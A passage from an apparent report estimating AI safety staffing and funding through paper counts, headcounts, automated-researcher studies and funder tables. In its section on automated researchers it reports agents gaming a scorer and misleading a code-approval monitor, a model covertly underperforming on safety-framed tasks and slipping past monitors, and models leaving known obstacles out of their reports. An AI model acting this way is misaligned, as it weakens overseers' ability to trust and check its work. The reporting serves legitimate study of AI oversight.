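The staff count and the team's list don't cover the same organisations either. Some of the 150 papers may be linked only by a grant. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers across all years, and a university group that it funds will often be missing from the staff count. If 50 of the 150 papers were linked only by a grant, just 100 would correspond to the 620 FTEs, and the total would rise to 5,900. Shared papers would also raise the total. Google DeepMind's researchers appear on 107 papers but lead only 42, so people elsewhere do a good part of the work on papers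 that count as linked. Organisations that are in the staff count but not on the team's list would instead lower the total.

Missed affiliations matter less. The team thinks it overlooked about 10% of them. Even if each missed affiliation were on a different paper, there would be 167 linked papers instead of 150, and the total would be 3,500.

| Assumption changed | Technical FTEs |
|---|---|
| None | 3,900 |
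| 10% of linked papers missed | 3,500 |
| 50 of the linked papers have only a grant in common | 5,900 |
| Outside researchers publish twice as much per FTE | 2,300 |
| Outside researchers publish four times as much per FTE | 1,450 |
| 10% missed, and four times as much per FTE | 1,350 |
| 50 grant-only papers, and twice as much per FTE | 3,300 |

The range in the last two rows seems more sensible than 3,900, because outside researchers almost certainly publish more at conferences per year of work. Nobody has measured how much more, and a better figure would change the range. It is still two to five times the staff count, which makes 80,000 Hours' suggestion of a "few thousand people" easier to believe. A ministry that spent £10 million on 50 FTEs at £200,000 each would enlarge the technical field by about 2–4%, compared with 8% if the field is measured by the staff count alone.

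The number of people involved is larger again, because many work on safety only briefly. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to pick out papers on safety or AI ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found 9,634 people who had written on safety but not ethics. Of these, 8,401 (87%) had one paper and 1,233 had two or more.

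Some of the 8,401 are newcomers who will publish again, and the data do not include NeurIPS or ICML for 2025. But many are probably students who moved on to another subject, or specialists who helped with a single experiment. If each spent three months on their paper, their work would average only 350 FTEs a year over the six years. A minister who heard that "nearly 10,000 researchers" publish on AI safety would greatly overestimate how much work they do.

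### Leech's case that academia already contributes a lot

The suggestion that outsiders do much of the work is older than these data. Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, objected to the usual picture of a field with fewer than a hundred people. Leech, then a doctoral student, started from a rough figure of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, and asked how much of their work would help to control very advanced systems, whether or not they intended it to:

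$$\text{relevant share}=C\,a\,b+S\,b$$

Here $C$ is the share of AI research that goes into making systems more capable, and $S$ is the share that goes into the safety of current systems. The fraction of capabilities research that also helps with current safety is $a$, and the fraction of current safety research that also helps with advanced systems is $b$.

With invented values of 80% for $C$, 5% for $S$, 5% for $a$ and 10% for $b$, the relevant share is 0.9%, or the equivalent of 810 out of 90,000 academics. Leech then assumed that this work is 80% less effective than work aimed directly at the problem, which leaves the equivalent of 162 dedicated researchers. At the time, he knew of 37 people who posted on the Alignment Forum and worked on alignment full-time. He concluded that academia was contributing at least on the same order as the dedicated organisations, and he expected its contribution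 to become much larger.

The result depends most on $b$, because it multiplies both terms. If research on today's systems turns out to be useless for later ones, the academic contribution is zero no matter how many academics there are. Leech accepted this, and called his estimates very uncertain. Readers mostly criticised the 80% discount. One thought that alignment needs people who are deliberately trying to solve it, and guessed that the dedicated organisations did about 70% of the work by value. He noted that Leech had listed nine academic contributions from two decades, but had rated two that dedicated researchers made in 2019 alone as more significant. Another thought that working without the risk in mind might make research less useful by 10% or by 98%. Leech later decided that his numbers were wrong but his argument was sound.

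Hilton used a version of this method in his estimate for 80,000 Hours, which has a very wide interval because he had to guess the overlaps. The conference data require less guessing because they count papers whose main subject is safety and leave out most of the neighbouring work that Leech had to include. They also support his forecast about volume, since 84% of the retrievable safety papers in 2026 have no link to a listed organisation or funder.

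Paper counts cannot settle the argument about value. Applying Leech's 80% discount to the 804 unlinked papers makes them equivalent to 161 linked papers, slightly more than the actual 150. For the listed organisations to be doing 70% of the work by value, an unlinked paper would have to be worth 8% as much as a linked one, a discount of 92%. Both discounts are guesses. A funder could get better evidence fairly cheaply by asking specialists to rate a sample of linked and unlinked papers without telling them who wrote which.

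## Safety staff and automated researchers inside AI companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are probably among the largest employers of AI safety researchers, and their researchers are the hardest to count. None of the three publishes a breakdown of staff by type of work, so outsiders have to guess from web pages, papers and job titles.

Even a published breakdown would be of limited help, because the categories overlap. Suppose one employee trains a model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, another protects the model from theft, another writes the rules for customers, and another reviews conversations that users have reported. A company could list all four under "safety", although only the one who trains the model does anything like alignment research. Outsiders may not be able to identify her by job title either, since it may well be "member of technical staff".

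Companies also spread safety work across teams. If 2,000 engineers each spend 5% of their time on it, they add up to 100 full-time equivalents, but the OECD's threshold of one-tenth of a person's working time would exclude them all.

Counts also go out of date quickly. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported a former researcher's claim that OpenAI had lost nearly half of its staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work).

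### Olson's tally

The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) made the most direct attempt at a count in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. The companies declined to give her figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work. The firm found 373 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or at most 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees, according to *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Mint's syndicated copy of the column. Anthropic has 119 of them, and the other three companies have 254 combined.

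Six months earlier, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put technical safety staff at 40 for Anthropic, 30 for Google DeepMind and 15 for OpenAI. Growth explains little of the difference. At 20–30% a year, which seems reasonable for the field as a whole, Anthropic's 40 would have become 44 to 46 by March 2026. Even if its safety staff had doubled in those six months, the total would have been 80, which is 39 short of 119.

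Most of the gap probably comes from different definitions. McAleese counted only people on full-time safety and interpretability teams, and accepted that he could be missing many who work on safety some of the time. Glass.ai deliberately searched more widely. Its definition of safety work included keeping AI tools secure and preventing them from causing psychosis in users, and it looked at people with generic job titles, fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounty schemes, which pay people to report faults.

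Olson describes the 373 as working full-time on safety, which seems inconsistent with counting bug bounty participants, since most of them are outsiders who do it in their spare time. The figure is better read as a headcount. If it includes people who are not employees, safety's share of the 11,000 is below 3.4%.

It could still be too low overall, since a search of public profiles misses anyone whose profile is vague or absent. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but again gave no figures. Anthropic added that safety was part of all its key teams' work. These replies are weak evidence, because a company that wants to look careful would say the same whether or not it was true.

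Replacing McAleese's 85 people at the three companies with Olson's 373 would raise his technical total from 604 to about 890. That is too high for technical safety if many of the 373 work on security or user protection, and certainly too high for alignment alone. But the definition used at four companies can change the estimated size of the whole field by almost half.

### Judging companies by their publications

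Published research might show how companies divide their effort even if they keep staff numbers private. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. Finke used a language model, Gemini Flash 3, to estimate from each title the probabilities that the work concerned safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to estimate how safety's share of its publications had changed over time.

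Safety's share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. Finke concluded that someone judging OpenAI and Anthropic by their current output alone might rank them equally. He also warned against comparing the companies too closely, because DeepMind's data comes from an index of papers and the other two companies' data comes from posts on their websites. He thinks the index better reflects how researchers spend their time. OpenAI also seems more selective than Anthropic about what it posts, and the study gives a short announcement the same weight as a year's research.

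When Finke posted the study on a forum as *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, readers found more serious problems. One commented that the study had missed many safety posts that Anthropic puts on a separate alignment blog. Finke agreed that he would need to add them. The missing posts could explain part of Anthropic's decline if the company moved safety work to that blog over time.

Another reader objected that companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable. Suppose a company has 90 capabilities researchers and 10 safety researchers, and each writes one paper a year. If it publishes everything, safety makes up 10% of its papers. If it withholds 80 of the capabilities papers, safety's share rises to 50% with the same staff. A rising share, such as OpenAI's, could therefore come from either greater secrecy or more safety work. Publications are a poor way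 to estimate staff unless the company also discloses how much it withholds.

### Classifying job postings

A more systematic method comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown centre that runs ETO. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026) presents a way to count Americans who build AI systems rather than just use them at work. Nobody seems to have applied this method to alignment staff, but much of it would carry over.

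They began by defining which jobs to count, based on whether the role directly contributes to the technical development of AI systems and whether it requires specialised AI skills. A job counts if the answer on development is "yes", or if it is "maybe" and the role definitely requires the skills. Experts applied this definition to 1,023 job postings, and 230 qualified.

As ETO did with papers, Rathinam and Kinoshita then used simple rules to label another 50,000 postings and trained a statistical model on the result. On 108 postings that they had labelled by hand as a test, the model found 43 of the 45 AI development jobs and wrongly marked seven others. (Their table swaps the sizes of the two groups, but the error rates fit only this way round.)

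To estimate the number of employees from job advertisements, they multiplied the share of each occupation's postings that were for AI development by the number of people in that occupation, then added up the results. The total for March 2026 was about 519,000. The centre's older method, which counted everyone in certain occupations, gives nearly 28 million, 54 times as many.

This approach would let researchers argue about a written definition of alignment work, measure how often the model applies it wrongly, and repeat the count every year. But alignment researchers are so rare that even a low error rate would distort the count, as it does in ETO's. If a model wrongly marked one in every thousand of the 519,000 AI developers as an alignment researcher, it would add about 500 people, nearly as many as McAleese found in technical safety worldwide. A test on 108 postings is too small to detect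 an error rate that low.

The step from postings to employees is also risky because it assumes that an occupation's vacancies have the same mix of work as its existing jobs, which Rathinam and Kinoshita say nobody has tested directly for AI roles. For example, if 50 of 1,000 research scientists work on alignment, and their employers advertise 200 new research scientist jobs, 50 of them in alignment, then alignment makes up a quarter of the postings. The method would estimate 250 alignment researchers instead of 50. It would therefore overcount any team that is growing faster than the rest of its occupation. Classifying employee profiles directly would avoid this, but only where people describe their work in enough detail.

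### Automated alignment researchers

All of these methods count people, but AI systems now do some of the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, published in August 2026, Anthropic researchers Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser. The agents ran on the company's Claude Opus 4.8 model and tried to correct ten failures in small open models. The failures included deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, revealing private information and complying with disguised harmful requests.

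Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier methods, propose a way to retrain the model, and describe it in a short paper before seeing any results. Once another AI system had approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the new version on three to five benchmarks, and the agent tried again. For each benchmark, the score is the part of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

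$$\text{closed fraction}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{\text{optimum}-\text{baseline}}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which makes it hard to do well by exploiting a single test. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks but none of it on the third scores zero, while one that closes 20% on all three scores 0.2.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on another benchmark that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues then tested selected methods on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size, and the improvement held. They also tested the methods with Petri, an auditing tool in which an AI system invents situations and converses with the model, and found that they reduced bad behaviour in almost every case.

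The retrained models scored lower on following instructions in all ten cases, and by about 10 to 12 points in five of them. The study's check on general ability did not flag these drops because it used so few test questions that it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical safety, who proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea and could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

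That is less impressive than it sounds, because the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts per failure, compared with about four human ideas. If every human and AI attempt were drawn independently from the same pool of methods, the agents would still win on any one failure 97% of the time, and on all seven about 80% of the time. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison.

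An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Running five agents for 6.4 hours cost about $130, excluding graphics processors, compared with up to $1,200 for one human idea. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference to their results. This suggests that they didn't need an experienced researcher to set their direction, although they had read plenty of research by such people.

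Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to a company's real work, in which Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, so the comparison may overstate the quality of its work.

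### Research questions without a benchmark

Many alignment questions have no benchmark, and agents have done much worse on open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had an agent try to answer one question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when the tables given to a model no longer resemble its training data. One of the original paper's authors graded the agent's work on each question as a conference reviewer would.

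The agents also ran on Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of credit for the model, and further credit for graphics processors. They searched the literature, fixed faults on rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments with very little help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Both graders thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents then abandoned good ideas after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. AI reviewers kept recommending rejection, often for the same reasons as the human graders, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped.

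Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew an AI system had written the work, had already answered the questions in their own way, and are co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. But neither rejection was close, and when the team repeated one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, its work had most of the same problems. They have not yet tested newer models such as Claude Opus 5, which may do better.

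Opus 4.8 succeeded in one study and failed in the other. The studies differ in several ways, but the most likely explanation is that Chen and colleagues had already decided what a good answer was and built a program to test for it. In the other study, the agents had to judge for themselves whether their evidence was good enough, and they judged badly.

A headcount misses what the agents achieve. A company could use them to correct many well-understood failures without its number of safety staff changing. Counting agents as staff would not solve this. Five agents working for 48 hours put in 240 hours, about an eighth of a person's working year, but in that time they may test 150 methods for one problem and make no progress on another. It would be more useful for companies to report staff, computing time and checked results separately.

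### Paying for the checks

Funders can now buy research by paying for computing time as well as people, which changes the first of the three steps from funding to lower risk. For problems with good benchmarks, computing time may be much cheaper than people. But someone has to check whether the results are right, and so far that has taken skilled human time.

In the Anthropic study, researchers did much of this work before the agents started. They inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses for every benchmark they considered. With four to six benchmarks for each of the ten failures, that comes to 2,000 to 3,000 items, not counting any rejected benchmarks. If each item took three minutes, the inspection took 100 to 150 hours and would cost $15,000 to $22,500 at $150 an hour. Running five agents on each of the ten failures for the full 48 hours costs at most $9,600 in model fees. Later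 projects can reuse the benchmarks, so checking would cost less with each one.

Open-ended research allows no such saving, because an expert must assess each new result. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers because grading each one takes days. At $150 an hour, two eight-hour days of grading cost $2,400, about twice the model fees for either agent.

Checking the research may also become harder. Bowkis and Buhl (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that human reviewers are likely to miss errors in automated alignment research. Training an agent to satisfy reviewers removes only the mistakes they notice. The remaining errors may look unlike human mistakes, and some arguments may be too hard for any human to assess. Agents built from the same model may also make the same mistake. If three people each have an independent 20% chance of missing a flaw, all three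 will miss it less than 1% of the time, but three copies of one model with the same error rate might all miss it nearly 20% of the time.

This is an argument, not an experimental result, but it applies to the Anthropic study, where Opus 4.8 both did the research and looked for cheating. It caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but eight had tried to mislead the system that approved their code. None of the 39 attempts became a reported method. Nobody knows how much cheating the monitor missed, so the true rate could be higher.

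OpenAI has since found a different problem with its own model, GPT-6 Astra, which did worse on coding tasks presented as safety research than on matched tasks presented as capabilities research. According to the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the model met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on the safety versions and 16% on the others. OpenAI's monitors did not flag most of the sessions in which researchers had first noticed the problem. The post quotes Marcus Williams as saying there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. Whatever the reason, a funder who buys computing time for safety research could get less work from it than a company using the same model for capabilities research. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI also found the two successor models more likely to leave out known obstacles when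 reporting on their work.

The need to check results can limit what extra money buys. Suppose an automated result costs £1,000 in computing and takes a specialist 16 hours to check. Ten specialists who each spend 800 hours a year on checking can handle 500 results, which cost £500,000 to produce. The ministry then offers another £500,000, and a specialist costs £200,000 a year.

| Use of the extra £500,000 | Results produced | Results checked |
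|---|---|---|
| No extra money | 500 | 500 |
| All on computing | 1,000 | 500 |
| Two specialists and £100,000 of computing | 600 | 600 |
| All on computing, if a check takes 8 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Spending all the money on computing doubles the number of results but adds no checked results. Hiring two specialists adds 100 checked results, but experienced researchers are already scarce and the ministry may not find them. Halving the time per check adds far more, so research into faster and more reliable checking could be worth more to the ministry than extra computing or staff.

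## Adding up what is spent on AI safety

No statistical office collects figures on AI safety spending. Every published total comes from someone who lists the funders they know, reads those funders' grant databases and announcements, and guesses the rest.

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based giving, estimated that AI safety received about $9 million in 2017. McAleese made a fuller estimate for 2023. In grant databases, he found about $46 million from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, or roughly $80 million in all. His rougher figures for companies, universities and individual donors bring the total to about $125 million. Those figures include $10 million from a US National Science Foundation programme, but Open Philanthropy supplied a quarter of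 that programme's money, so he probably counted some of it twice.

### The 2026 funder bulletin

The most complete current list is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund runs a website where donors fund projects in public, and it is one of the 13 funders in its own table. The 1 November edition gives these figures, in millions of dollars.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
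|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | The funder's own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Guess from $130 million of grants in preparation |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target in hiring material, since deleted |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | Money it plans to "mobilize" |
| SFF | 35 | 64 | Grants recommended, all causes |
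| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Guess |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Ten months scaled up to twelve |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 | Part of a pledge lasting several years |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Ten months scaled up to twelve |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 | Guess from the money left |
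| Sum of the rows | 566 | 1,852 | |

The summer edition's rows came to about $0.55 billion for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. The totals have hardly changed since, partly because changes in individual rows happened to offset each other. Longview's 2026 figure fell by $150 million, while SFF's more than doubled and Astralis appeared for the first time with $100 million.

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) is funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It accounts for 72% of the 2025 total, so an error in its row matters more than errors in all the others. Manifund got $409 million by adding $324 million from an AI fund and $85 million from a global catastrophic risks fund, both listed in Coefficient's public database. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a 2025 total of $351 million for technical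 AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations). If those categories cover everything relevant, Manifund's figure is $58 million too high.

The forecast for 2026 looks sound as an estimate of what Coefficient will commit. It committed $168 million in 2024 and says it is on track for over $1 billion this year, even though staff time limits how many grants it can make. In August alone it committed $352 million to its AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025. The $1 billion excludes biosecurity, which accounts for more than $150 million so far in 2026.

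The public database does not show this. By mid-October it listed only $287 million from the two funds for 2026. It did not include the largest AI safety grant Coefficient has ever made, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Anyone relying on the database would have thought that Coefficient was cutting back. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025), which covers giving by the effective altruism movement, similarly said that figures for the latest year depend heavily on how early each funder publishes.

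Longview advises wealthy donors and runs a few funds of its own. The $60 million for 2025 comes from a post by a member of its team. A later job advertisement gave $75 million, but that figure covered all of Longview's giving, including nuclear weapons policy. For 2026, the summer edition gave $350 million. A running total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, and doubling that $177 million increase gives $354 million for the year.

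Doubling assumes that the second half of the year will resemble the first, which is a poor assumption for a funder that makes a few large grants. The $200 million estimate that replaced the doubled figure is hardly better. If the total on the website was for money already moved, Longview would have nearly reached its annual target by June.

The same method gave too low a figure for Manifund itself. It forecast $6 million for the year, based on about $3 million in the first half, but donors had already given $7 million through the site by 1 November. The $11 million figure for BlueDot is probably too low as well. BlueDot trains people for AI safety and biosecurity, and began making grants in large numbers only this year. Its published grants rose by $1.2 million in the last 17 days of October. At that pace, it would finish the year at about $13 million.

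Several other rows list funders' hopes as forecasts. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, plans to give "up to" $100 million across all its interests, which include animal welfare. Astralis, which pools donations from more than a dozen people, had mobilised $60 million by August and wanted to reach $100 million by December. But its goal for 2027 is to *grant* $100 million, which suggests that it will grant less than that in 2026. The German investor Jan Beckers launched the GTR fund in mid-September with €50 million to spend over three to seven years, or €7–17 million a year, so spending $10 million in its first three and a half months would be surprisingly fast.

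Some early estimates of grant totals were too low. SFF, which is mainly financed by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, had expected to distribute $14–28 million in its main round, but recommended $63 million after Moskovitz joined as a second funder. Lightcone Commons, a new platform where part-time evaluators advise several donors, originally expected $15–25 million for its first round and now expects about $45 million. It had not published a list of grants by 1 November.

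### Money counted twice

Some of this money appears in more than one row. In 2025, Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot's own grants are listed separately. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which makes quick grants on behalf of several donors, sent $2.8 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August and became the Transformative AI Fund, put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons.

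Even if BlueDot's whole row and both of these transfers are counted twice, they add only about $16 million, less than 1% of the 2026 total. Manifund warns about such overlaps but thinks they don't change the overall picture, which is true of the known ones.

Larger amounts could be counted twice when organizations advise donors. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, it directed over $200 million last year from donors other than its main backers. Longview also directs other people's money, and if both advise on the same gift, both may report it. Outsiders can't check this because neither publishes a full list of which donor paid for what.

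Double counting gets much worse when someone adds recipients' announcements to funders' figures. The research non-profit FAR.AI reported over $30 million of commitments for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). It names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among its supporters, which each have their own row in the table. Pooled funds raise the same problem. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the backers of its fund of over $10 million, along with Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn. Adding that fund to the table would count some philanthropic money twice and also bring in company money.

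### Promised, raised and spent

A grant can appear in a total long before anyone spends it. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* lists a $28.7 million grant from Coefficient, dated September 2025 and meant to last three years. All of it counts towards 2025, although FAR.AI would spend about $9.6 million a year if it used the money evenly. Similarly, Coefficient's new grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

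When commitments grow this fast, the delay makes a big difference. Suppose Coefficient paid every commitment in two equal parts, half in the year it made the promise and half in the next. Its payments would be

$$\text{2025: }\frac{168+351}{2}\approx 260\qquad\text{2026: }\frac{351+1{,}000}{2}\approx 675$$

in millions of dollars. The two-year schedule is invented, but some delay of this kind is certain. With $260 million in place of the $409 million, the philanthropic total for 2025 falls from $566 million to about $417 million.

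Funds also raise money before they give it away. Longview Philanthropy's main AI fund raised $20 million and paid out $11.1 million in its first nine months, according to *Frontier AI Fund*. The gap is larger at the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI. In June it said it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", but by November it had not published the recipients. In September the press reported that it had committed $815 million across all its programmes, which include curing diseases, but had paid less than $200 million. The $250 million in the table is a guess based on an announcement.

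### What the totals include and miss

SFF's row counts all its grants as AI safety spending. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classified the organisations SFF recommended that year from their websites, and put AI's share at 86%. On that basis, about $5 million of the $35 million went to other causes. The error could be far larger for the OpenAI Foundation's resilience work, which also covers biological threats, cyberattacks and AI's effects on young people.

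Separating alignment from the rest of AI safety is even harder. Coefficient's $351 million includes security and fieldbuilding, and Astralis mostly supports governance and capacity in Asia and Europe. None of the 13 rows has a separate figure for alignment research in the narrow sense. An official who wants one would have to read and classify each grant, and many of the grants are secret.

Longview sends the reports on its private funds only to donors. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* explains that this lets Longview support confidential or riskier projects. This may help the projects, but outsiders have to estimate the total. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund doesn't publish annual figures either. The bulletin puts its 2026 giving at $40 million, based on private communications, while Manifund's own grant database puts it at $25 million.

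That database is Manifund's *Trace* (2026), which gathers records from funders' websites, American charities' tax returns and recipients' disclosures. An AI system assigns most of the cause labels, and the compilers add a best guess for funders that report nothing. They mark these guesses, as *Announcing Trace* explains, but the marks are easily lost when somebody copies the total. The database recorded $2.8 billion of AI safety funding at its launch in August and $3.5 billion by 1 November. Some of the increase came from new grants, but the compilers were also adding sources, so the difference does not measure new spending.

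The bulletin also leaves out some money. It has no 2025 figure for Astralis, which gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months. Manifund leaves other donors out of the table, including the Future of Life Institute, which made $7 million of grants in 2025, and Nvidia, which in October pledged computing worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The only public money included is what passes through joint funds.

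A reasonable estimate is that philanthropists committed $500–570 million to AI safety in 2025, though they may have paid out closer to $400 million. The $1.85 billion for 2026 is mostly money that funders intend to give, but Coefficient's part of it is well supported.

### What companies spend

No large AI company reports what it spends on safety. Anthropic has been preparing to sell shares to the public, which under American law requires a detailed prospectus. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026) reports that the draft prospectus did not disclose spending on safety research and described the returns on that spending as unclear.

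One way to estimate what companies spend on AI safety is to start from staff numbers. In 2023 McAleese multiplied the size of each company's safety team by a typical salary, then doubled the result to cover the employer's other costs. He estimated that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the smaller company Conjecture together spent $32 million a year, with a range of $19–54 million. His total cost per person at the three large companies was $400,000 to $600,000.

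At $500,000 each, the 85 people he counted at those three companies in 2025 would cost about $43 million a year. The 373 people Olson reported, including some at xAI, would cost $187 million. Pay has probably risen since 2023, so both estimates may be too low. They also include little for computing, which may now cost more than the staff.

Anthropic spent about 6% of the computing it used for AI research on safety in a sample week in July, according to its September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company calls this figure conservative because it counted work as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally. In the same post, Anthropic proposed regular reporting of how it divides its computing power.

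The 6% figure is not in dispute, but the post also gave a figure of 12%, which journalists have interpreted in two ways. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, takes it as safety's share of the research that AI systems carry out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) takes it as AI-driven research's share of all research computing, which would not measure safety work.

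Anthropic has not said how much of its computing spending goes to research, so turning safety's 6% into dollars requires an assumption. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that computing and infrastructure cost the company $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, including the cost of running Claude for customers. If between a quarter and a half of that went to research, safety's 6% would be $134 million to $269 million for the six months, or about $270 million to $540 million a year.

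These figures are illustrations, since the research share is invented and one week in July may not be typical. Even so, one company's computing for safety could be worth nearly as much as all the philanthropic commitments of 2025, and estimates based on salaries would miss most of it.

Any total that includes companies is therefore a guess. *Safety Spending at Scale*, a wiki page, cites a model in which spending starts at about $500 million a year and should rise three to ten times, to $2–5 billion, although three times $500 million is only $1.5 billion. Philanthropic commitments alone passed $500 million in 2025. Adding company spending might bring the total to $600 million or well over $1 billion, depending on which staff count one uses and whether computing is included.

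### Dollars per person

Dividing the bulletin's $566 million by McAleese's 1,100 FTEs gives about $515,000 per person for 2025. The spending and headcount figures come from different lists, so this ratio does not show what a researcher costs.

Philanthropy pays for few if any of the 140 people whom McAleese counted at AISI and four AI companies. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has about forty people and raised an estimated $20 million from investors, according to *Regranting in 2026*. The grant total doesn't include that money. But grants do support academics and students whom McAleese left out, and pay for computing, events and buildings.

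Each row below changes one or two things in the division.

| Money and people included | Million dollars | FTEs | Dollars per FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 566 | 1,100 | 515,000 |
| Coefficient at its own figure of $351 million | 508 | 1,100 | 462,000 |
| Coefficient's commitments paid over two years | 417 | 1,100 | 379,000 |
| Without staff at AISI and the four companies | 566 | 960 | 590,000 |
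| With 1,350 technical FTEs, from paper counts | 566 | 1,850 | 306,000 |
| With 3,300 technical FTEs, from paper counts | 566 | 3,800 | 149,000 |

The last two rows use the headcount range suggested by conference papers, plus 500 non-technical staff. These rows are no more reliable than the first, because universities pay many of the additional people.

Research organisations' own accounts are a better guide. McAleese used the tax returns of two American non-profits to work out how much each spent in total for every dollar of wages. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), known mainly for theoretical work, spent $1.60, and Redwood Research, which runs experiments on language models, spent $3.30. If the average salary at both were $150,000, a figure chosen here only for comparison, an employee would cost $240,000 at MIRI and $495,000 at Redwood. Computing probably explains some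 of the difference, along with offices, travel and events. Both ratios date from 2023 or earlier, and experiments have become more expensive since.

Anthropic paid people $150 an hour in its study of automated researchers. Over a year of 1,920 hours, that comes to $288,000, which falls between the two figures and excludes computing and office costs. A funder with $10 million could expect to pay for about 42 people doing theoretical work at the first institute's costs, or 20 at Redwood's. The crude figure of $515,000 is close to Redwood's only by coincidence.

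The same division gives a very misleading figure for 2026. If the 1,100 FTEs grew by 20–30%, the bulletin's $1.85 billion would come to $1.3–1.4 million each, more than twice the previous year's figure. Some of the increase may be real, since Coefficient Giving now encourages its strongest grantees to ask for more computing and higher salaries. But much of it is money promised for 2027 and 2028, to pay people the organisations have not yet hired.

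## The argument that each doubling of resources yields the same benefit

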